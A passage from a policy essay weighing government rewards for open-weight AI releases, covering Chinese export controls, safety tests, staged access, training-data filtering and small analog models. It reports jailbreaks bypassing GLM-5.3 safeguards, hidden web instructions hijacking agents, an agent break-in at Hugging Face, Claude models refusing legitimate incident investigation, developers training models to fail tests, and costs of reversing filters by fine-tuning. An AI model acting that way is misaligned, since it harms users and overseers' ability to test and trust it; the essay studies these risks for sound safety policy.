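The Chinese government cannot recall an equivalent model that is already on thousands of hard disks. But a developer who publishes first, expecting a Chinese lab to catch up in two months, is relying on Chinese policy, which could change before then.

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's policy on open weights is unsettled. In July President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster notes that Xi then turned to security and control, and that the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. He also argues that the government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights. It must therefore have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

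Webster sees good reasons for Beijing to let releases continue. Releases bring business to companies like Alibaba, put Chinese technology into products around the world, and help startups attract investors. They also suit companies that are short of chips, since foreign users can run the models on their own hardware. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop them, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the best models need very expensive machines.

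He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on China itself could do it. When he wrote in August, British and American testers had rated Chinese models well behind the frontier at hacking. Since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro has performed about as well as Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests, so Beijing has more reason to worry about such attacks.

China's government appears to worry about foreign access to the country's best models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting that access. The options included barring public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect the government to keep the most sensitive models in China, review frontier models for security, and let developers release basic ones freely.

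On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. It would also ban exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that the controls would not cover technology that is already public. Exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licences.

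The exemption for public technology protects models that have already been released, but it doesn't clearly cover future ones. Officials could still refuse a simplified licence. It is also unclear whether a general model that is very good at writing exploits would count as technology for generating malicious code. If it did, the ban could cover the models that American developers most need to cite.

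CNAS's October commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft export controls as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. "Potential" seems right, because the ministry calls the revision routine, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the month after the draft appeared. That model has strong hacking abilities, so it was an obvious one to stop if Beijing had wanted to stop such releases.

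Companies may also close their models without any order from the state. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a report from April that some Chinese labs had begun to keep the weights of their latest models private, because they couldn't afford to give away models that were expensive to train. Safety is a newer reason for holding weights back. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch, having first given selected partners access. An analyst at Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

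The most likely outcome is probably that Chinese labs continue to publish ordinary models but hold back some of the most capable. That would weaken the counterfactual argument, because foreign supply would be least reliable for the models whose release is most dangerous. An American government should therefore count a Chinese model only once it is available.

### Could American models displace Chinese ones?

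Hedlin makes a more positive case for paying American developers. He argues that people abroad will use open models whatever Washington does, so if Americans don't supply them, China will spread more dangerous ones. He doesn't think closed models can take their place, because open ones offer advantages in price and control. Since the United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and a strong safety research community, he thinks it could find better ways to remove dangerous abilities and build guardrails that users can't easily strip out.

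Brookings agrees that people everywhere will adopt the best open models they can get, and warns that American rules penalising openness would let other countries take the lead. It opposes banning Chinese models because it expects a ban to have the same effects as steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) likewise suggests that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

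Many governments build on open-weight models, so there is certainly demand to compete for. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of 40 language model projects that disclosed how they were built, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and another four combined that approach with training from scratch. The governments behind these 23 projects will depend to some extent on whoever publishes the next base model. Lawfare compares this with China's earlier export of telecoms equipment. After Ethiopia came to depend on its network, it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power.

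Displacing foreign models can reduce the risks to their users but does very little about deliberate misuse. A foreign hospital that replaces a Chinese model with a more robust American one is better protected, for example against web pages with hidden instructions that take over an AI agent. But a criminal has no reason to switch. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells a competing model. GLM-5.3 will remain available however many honest users stop using it.

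Safer models may also lose some of the customers they are meant to attract. Hugging Face first asked Claude models to help investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. The models refused much of the work because it looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2 instead. Brookings cites this as evidence that open models can improve security, and it is. But an American open model without hacking abilities, as Hedlin proposes, might not have been much help either.

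Displacement could still reduce misuse indirectly if Chinese labs adopted American safety methods. Hedlin suggests that the US should share such methods with China, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The idea is promising, but a government could fund and publish the research without subsidising the release of any models. Subsidised models would mainly help by showing that the methods work in a product people want.

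### A race or an agreement

A subsidy for American releases might also improve Chinese models. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that studied open weights in 2024, warned that developers in rival countries can learn about architecture and training from published models. Leading labs had already built similarly capable models based on the design of Meta's Llama 2. NTIA thought this could speed up global competition in military AI and undercut American limits on chip exports.

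The effect is probably smaller now than in 2024, since Chinese labs lead in open weights and American startups often borrow from them. It would be larger if a subsidy led to the release of models well ahead of any that Chinese developers had published. A subsidy could also add to competitive pressure, because a Chinese lab that sees Washington paying for open models may release its next one sooner, with less testing, to keep its users. Nobody has measured this, but in the invented example one month of acceleration does almost as much harm as publishing two months early.

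Alternatively, the American and Chinese governments could agree on what their developers may not publish. Hedlin thinks American open models would make such an agreement easier, because if both countries had frontier open models, each would be giving up something comparable. If only China had them, an American proposal would look like an attempt to cripple China's industry.

He is probably right about how Beijing would see it. But published weights are a poor bargaining chip, because a country can't take them back the way it can dismantle a missile under a treaty. The two sides could bargain only over future releases, and for that the United States would need developers who could publish strong models but haven't yet. OpenAI and Anthropic arguably meet that need today, though a promise to withhold models they never meant to publish wouldn't be much of a concession.

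The two governments share some fears. China's Commerce Ministry says its draft controls are partly meant to stop the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves, and American officials worry about this too. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

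An agreement to test models for hacking and biological risks before publishing the weights would be easier to monitor than most arms control agreements, because each side could download and test the other's released models without sending inspectors into its laboratories. But each side would discover a violation only after the release had become irreversible, so the threat of a response would have to deter violations. France and other countries with capable developers would eventually have to join.

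Until there is such an agreement, refusing to subsidise a dangerous American model won't stop a Chinese lab from releasing one. But it does give defenders the time until that happens, which UK AISI estimates at several months for hacking. That time is valuable because many organisations are slow to install patches.

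## What conditions could a reward carry?

Because release is irreversible, a government has to tell safe releases from dangerous ones before it rewards them. The obvious condition is that the model pass a safety test. A government could also require developers to open models in stages, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or publish a smaller model instead of their best one.

### Tests before release

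Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote their November 2026 framework for open-weight models whose dangerous abilities are close to the frontier. In it, Tse and colleagues judge a release on four dimensions:

- Deployment environment: where people will use the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm with it.
- Enabling capability: the abilities that a harmful plan would depend on.
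- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can offset. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country that screens DNA orders and patches its software quickly, but not in one that does neither. This complicates decisions about open weights, because a release reaches both countries at once.

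Tse and colleagues set the threshold lower for open models than for closed ones. An open release reaches everyone at once, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer. Testers can judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring, but they must judge an open one by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it.

Suppose a test of hacking ability runs from 0 to 100, and a score above 70 is unacceptable. A model scores 60 with its safeguards on, and 75 after an expert has removed them and trained it further. The model therefore passes only if its weights stay closed. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger, so testing only the safeguarded version is most misleading for the largest models.

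They sort releases into three zones. A green model can be released in full if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model needs restricted or staged access. A red model stays unreleased until a new assessment clears it. Developers should repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the training methods or the tools a model can use. Models well behind the frontier need only lighter checks, so most small developers would avoid the full ones.

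The framework would be hard to use for a reward as it stands, because Tse and colleagues recommend one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. That is reasonable for a developer assessing its own model, but a company that had lost $30m would want to know exactly why it failed, and investors couldn't predict the result. A government would need a fixed test and a published pass mark for each danger. It could use the four dimensions to set the marks, and lower a mark if defences get worse.

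Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also shows why developers shouldn't assess their own models. Tse and colleagues present it as an example of careful release, because security partners tested the model before the weights came out. But in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, and simple techniques got past its safeguards. It isn't obvious that the model belongs in the green zone.

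### Opening a model in stages

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a series of steps between a closed model and a downloadable one. The company, which publishes the Inkling models, would widen access only when the evidence supports it.

| Who gets access | What they can do | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted defenders | Use the model through a monitored service | Find and patch weaknesses before attackers do |
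| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune it on the company's computers | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine its weights and activations | Study how it fails and what it can do at worst |
| The public | Use it through a monitored service | Show how people try to misuse it |
| The public | Download the weights | Everything that openness allows |

The developer can stop at any row and can still revoke access at every row except the last. A model that is too risky to publish today may become safe to publish once defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

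Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the second row. It also admits it hasn't settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Until somebody answers those questions, a staged release could be little more than a delay.

Thinking Machines tested Inkling fairly thoroughly before publishing it. It ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for deceptive behaviour. Thinking Machines also trained versions that complied with harmful requests, to see what an attacker would get. These versions did no better on the dangerous tasks than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded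 that the release was unlikely to add material risk. That comparison is fair for one release, but it doesn't account for small increases in risk that add up across releases.

How long the stages should last depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, but many organisations need about a month to fix a known flaw. A longer wait would help them more, unless an equally capable model is already public.

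If the government pays a reward on the day of publication, a startup that is short of cash is likely to hurry through the stages before release. The government could instead pay part of the reward when defenders get access and the rest when the weights are released, with no bonus for releasing early.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge they block is still in the model. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from learning it.

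O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter worked in two steps:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a list of words common in papers on dangerous biology. It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

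The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage.

The researchers then tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of weapons. They had to discard many of the questions first, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the four-choice test. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. The filtered models matched an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

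The more important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text.

That is a big improvement, but it is still only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the harder part. The collection they used for the attack had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

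Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers put the relevant scientific abstract in front of the filtered models, they answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A second safeguard, added after training, blocked this, but no combination survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. (Someone who can find the right papers can also read them, so the model may add less in that case.)

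Later results are mixed. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses and stayed about as good on everything else. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins, which cost between $47 and $79, restored its ability to model viral sequences. The missing data was fairly easy to obtain in this case, because the proteins came from a public database.

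Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. During training, they repeatedly reversed the usual update on medical text, so that the model got worse at predicting it. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, the attack would still cost only about a thousand dollars.

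Filtering may not work for every danger. Casper and colleagues report that its effects seem to last when it removes a whole field of science, but not when it targets toxic language or a narrow topic. They also report that one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work against hacking, because attack and defence use much the same knowledge. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro got much better at building exploits despite such filtering, which is discouraging.

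A government could therefore reasonably ask for filtering in biology, where the possible harm is greatest and the evidence is best, but it shouldn't accept filtering in place of a test.

### Does publishing the data undo the filter?

Publishing the training data could show an attacker what the developer left out. Suppose a developer starts with 100 million pages from a named release of Common Crawl. It drops 60 million as duplicates or junk and 2 million as dangerous, and publishes the other 38 million. Anyone can compare the two collections and recover the 62 million missing pages, about one in 31 of which is dangerous. If the developer also publishes its filter, the attacker can pick out the 2 million dangerous pages and could train the model on them to put the knowledge back.

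O'Brien and colleagues faced this problem. They released their models and the filter's code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents the filter had removed. But most of their training text came from a public dataset, so somebody with the code and a similar word list could probably recover much of what they withheld. Their filtering run took a day and a half on 80 processors, which would cost about $12,000 at $4 per processor-hour. That is far less than $200,000, although the recovered set would be cruder, since their filter also caught many harmless documents.

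The conflict is limited, because a novelist looking for her book, or a researcher looking for test questions, needs only the text that the developer trained on, not the text it filtered out. The developer can publish the training text and withhold the removed text, the word list, the trained filter and any copy of the data from before filtering. It can still report how much it removed on each subject and how the model then scored. O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers mention filtering without giving even this much detail.

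Independent auditors should see the rest. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for security vulnerabilities, which developers can leave out of public documents if auditors and similar bodies can read about them. Without an auditor, a developer could train on pirated books, leave them out of the published data, and claim it had filtered them out as dangerous.

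The Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to release the code that prepared their training data, so a government that paid only for models meeting it could exclude the developers that filter most carefully. A reward would need an explicit exception for filtering code.

### A small model in place of the largest

If a lab's best model is too dangerous or too valuable to publish, a much smaller version might give researchers some of what they want. In *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose requiring each frontier lab to publish such a version, called an analog, within one to three months of launching the large model. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many weights as the large model, so a model with a trillion weights would need an analog with 5 to 50 billion. The lab would train the analog on the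 same data, distil the large model into it, and publish its weights under a permissive licence, with a model card, the training scripts and a general description of the data.

The idea depends on whether safety methods that work on the small model also work on the large one. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a model with half a billion weights and found a change to its activations that almost switched the backdoor off. When they translated the change for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. But a frontier model can be hundreds of times larger than either, and Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviour may appear only at that size.

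They put the cost at $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion weights, about 0.1% of the cost of a frontier model. This looks much too low if the lab has to use the same data. The estimate allows 5,700 processor-hours for training, which is enough for about 170 billion tokens at the processor speed assumed earlier for Apertus. Apertus 1.5 used about 17 trillion tokens of text. Training on all of it would take 100 times as long and cost about $7m at their prices. That is still cheap for a frontier lab, and far less than it would lose by publishing the large model.

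Google and OpenAI already publish small open-weight models, so a government should pay only for an analog trained on the same data as the flagship. Outsiders couldn't confirm this from the weights, so an auditor would have to. The analog would also need its own safety test, because distillation can pass on the flagship's dangerous knowledge.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests another substitute, a filtered model that a closed lab offers to the public while giving only trusted users the full one. A government could reward a lab for publishing the filtered model's weights. A hospital would get more from that model than from an analog, since it would still be good at most things. Either a filtered model or an analog could serve as the open version in the Manhattan Institute's proposal to trade antitrust protection for capable open versions.

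None of these substitutes would satisfy a business that wants to run the best model on its own servers. They mostly benefit researchers, and a government should set the reward for them on that basis.

### What happened to the 2024 plan

The US government once had the outline of a system for setting pass marks. In its 2024 study of open weights, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting them and too little to rule out restrictions for good. It recommended three steps:

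1. Collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, through audits, research and tests before release.
2. Evaluate the evidence against thresholds set for each risk.
3. Act when a risk crosses its threshold, for example by restricting access to the weights or by controlling the physical materials an attacker would need.

For every risk, officials would choose early warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses. For instance, if a closed model could guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure, officials might stop subsidising open models whose training data hadn't been filtered to remove the relevant biology. NTIA called the time between a closed model's gaining an ability and an open model's matching it the "policymaking runway". UK AISI's estimates put it at four to seven months for hacking, which is very little time to pass a law.

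Tse and colleagues help a developer decide about a single release, whereas NTIA wanted the government to monitor all releases together. NTIA's approach suits a reward programme better because it can catch small increases in risk that add up across releases. NTIA also wanted the government to support openness while watching for danger, and mentioned subsidies for open models.

But the plan needed experts and information. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. Some of the information was to come from Executive Order 14110, which required certain developers to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

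Parts of the first step remain in place. CAISI still tests open-weight models, though usually after their release, and measures how far they trail closed ones. The White House's voluntary review covers only closed models. The order behind it gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

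Reviewing closed models gives officials an early view of what open ones will probably do within months, which is what NTIA wanted. But the review has no planned response and no public threshold, so startups can't design their models to meet its standard. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the review's details were still secret on 10 September, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

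### An invented reward schedule

Suppose a government pays developers a share of each model's audited training cost: 3% for full documentation, 7% for the weights and 40% for the training data, up to $100m per model. The developer receives nothing, and may not publish the model under the programme, until the model has passed the safety test. Because the payments add up to only half the training cost, nobody can profit by training a useless model just to collect them. (All the figures are invented.)

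| | Small, fully open | Mid-sized, open-weight | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $4m | $60m | $1 billion |
| Safety test | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Documentation | $0.12m | $1.8m | $0 |
| Weights | $0.28m | $4.2m | $0 |
| Data | $1.6m | $24m | $0 |
| Total | $2m | $30m | $0 |

The small model comes from a non-profit that would have published everything anyway. The $2m doesn't change what the non-profit discloses, but it pays for half of its next model. If the non-profit can't afford to train the first model, a grant in advance would be more useful.

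The mid-sized model comes from a company that, like many others, publishes weights for its own commercial reasons and says very little about its data. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found that model's card much shorter than American labs' usual ones, with almost no documentation of the training data. If proper documentation costs the company $1.5m, the $1.8m would cover it. If disclosing the data costs $23m, as it did for the hypothetical developer in the earlier example, the company gains $1m by accepting the $24m. If the legal risk were slightly higher, the company would refuse, and the government would pay $6m for the weights and documentation alone.

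The payment for weights is the weakest part of the schedule. The $4.2m rewards a decision this company had already made, and it is far too small to persuade the earlier developer, which needed more than $32m to publish its weights. The government could drop this payment and spend the money on data, or reserve it for models it wants that nobody would otherwise release, as with an advance market commitment.

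The frontier model fails because it reliably helps with making a dangerous virus after testers fine-tune it. The lab loses a possible $100m reward but can still sell the model as a closed service. Filtering the data now would mean retraining the model for up to $1 billion, so the government has to announce its pass marks before labs start training. An analog that cost $7m to train would earn at most $0.7m for its weights and documentation. A lab wouldn't build one for that, so the government would have to pay a separate fixed sum or make analogs compulsory.

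The government could set a fixed pass mark for each danger and review it twice a year. The mark shouldn't simply be the level of the best Chinese open model, since that would leave the decision to Beijing.

### Who tests and who pays

With $100m at stake, a developer has good reason to choose a lenient tester, or to train its model to do badly on the test. The government should therefore choose the testers and give them the weights, so they can fine-tune the model and try to draw out abilities it doesn't show at first.

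Government agencies are the natural candidates to test models for biology and hacking risks, because some of the tests are too sensitive to share widely. According to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*, a July draft of the White House review assigned this testing to the National Security Agency and CAISI. Startups would need a firm deadline for the tests to be finished, such as that review's 30 days, and CAISI would probably need more staff to meet it for every applicant.

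CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which H.R. 10152 would direct to promote American open models. If the department also handed out the rewards, it would be judging the safety of models whose success it wanted to announce. A separate agency should run the programme. The testers should publish their results whether or not the model passes, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

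A $1m test would use up half of the small developer's reward. The government could pay for it, or use a cheaper screening test for models well behind the frontier, as Tse and colleagues suggest. Large companies can afford the fee, but they should pay it into a common fund so that no tester depends on a particular customer.

Taxpayers would probably pay for the rewards. There is some case for charging the chip makers and cloud companies that earn money when people run open models, although they would pass part of the cost on to users.

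### If a rewarded model later proves dangerous

A model can pass an honest test and become dangerous later if somebody finds a better way to fine-tune it or connects it to new tools. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model moves into the red zone, everyone involved with it has to respond. Hosting sites can remove the model and its known variants, cloud companies can stop running it, and the developer can warn users and help defenders. These measures work mainly against casual misuse.

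The government could hold back part of the reward. If it withheld $9m of the mid-sized developer's $30m for a year, the developer would have some reason to test carefully and to help if something went wrong. But the sum is small compared with the harm a dangerous model could do, and the government can rarely reclaim money that a startup has already spent.

Holding back reward money also gives the developer a reason to keep quiet about problems. A better rule would let the developer keep the full amount if it reports a danger promptly, and take it away only if the developer hid what it knew or misled the testers. The government could use any money it recovers to pay outsiders who find dangers first.

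Agencies may be reluctant to admit a mistake too, since the government would have tested the model and paid for its release. The programme's rules could require an automatic retest when a serious incident occurs or a new attack method appears, and suspend payments for similar models until the results are in. That wouldn't undo the first release, but it would keep the government from funding more releases with the same flaw.
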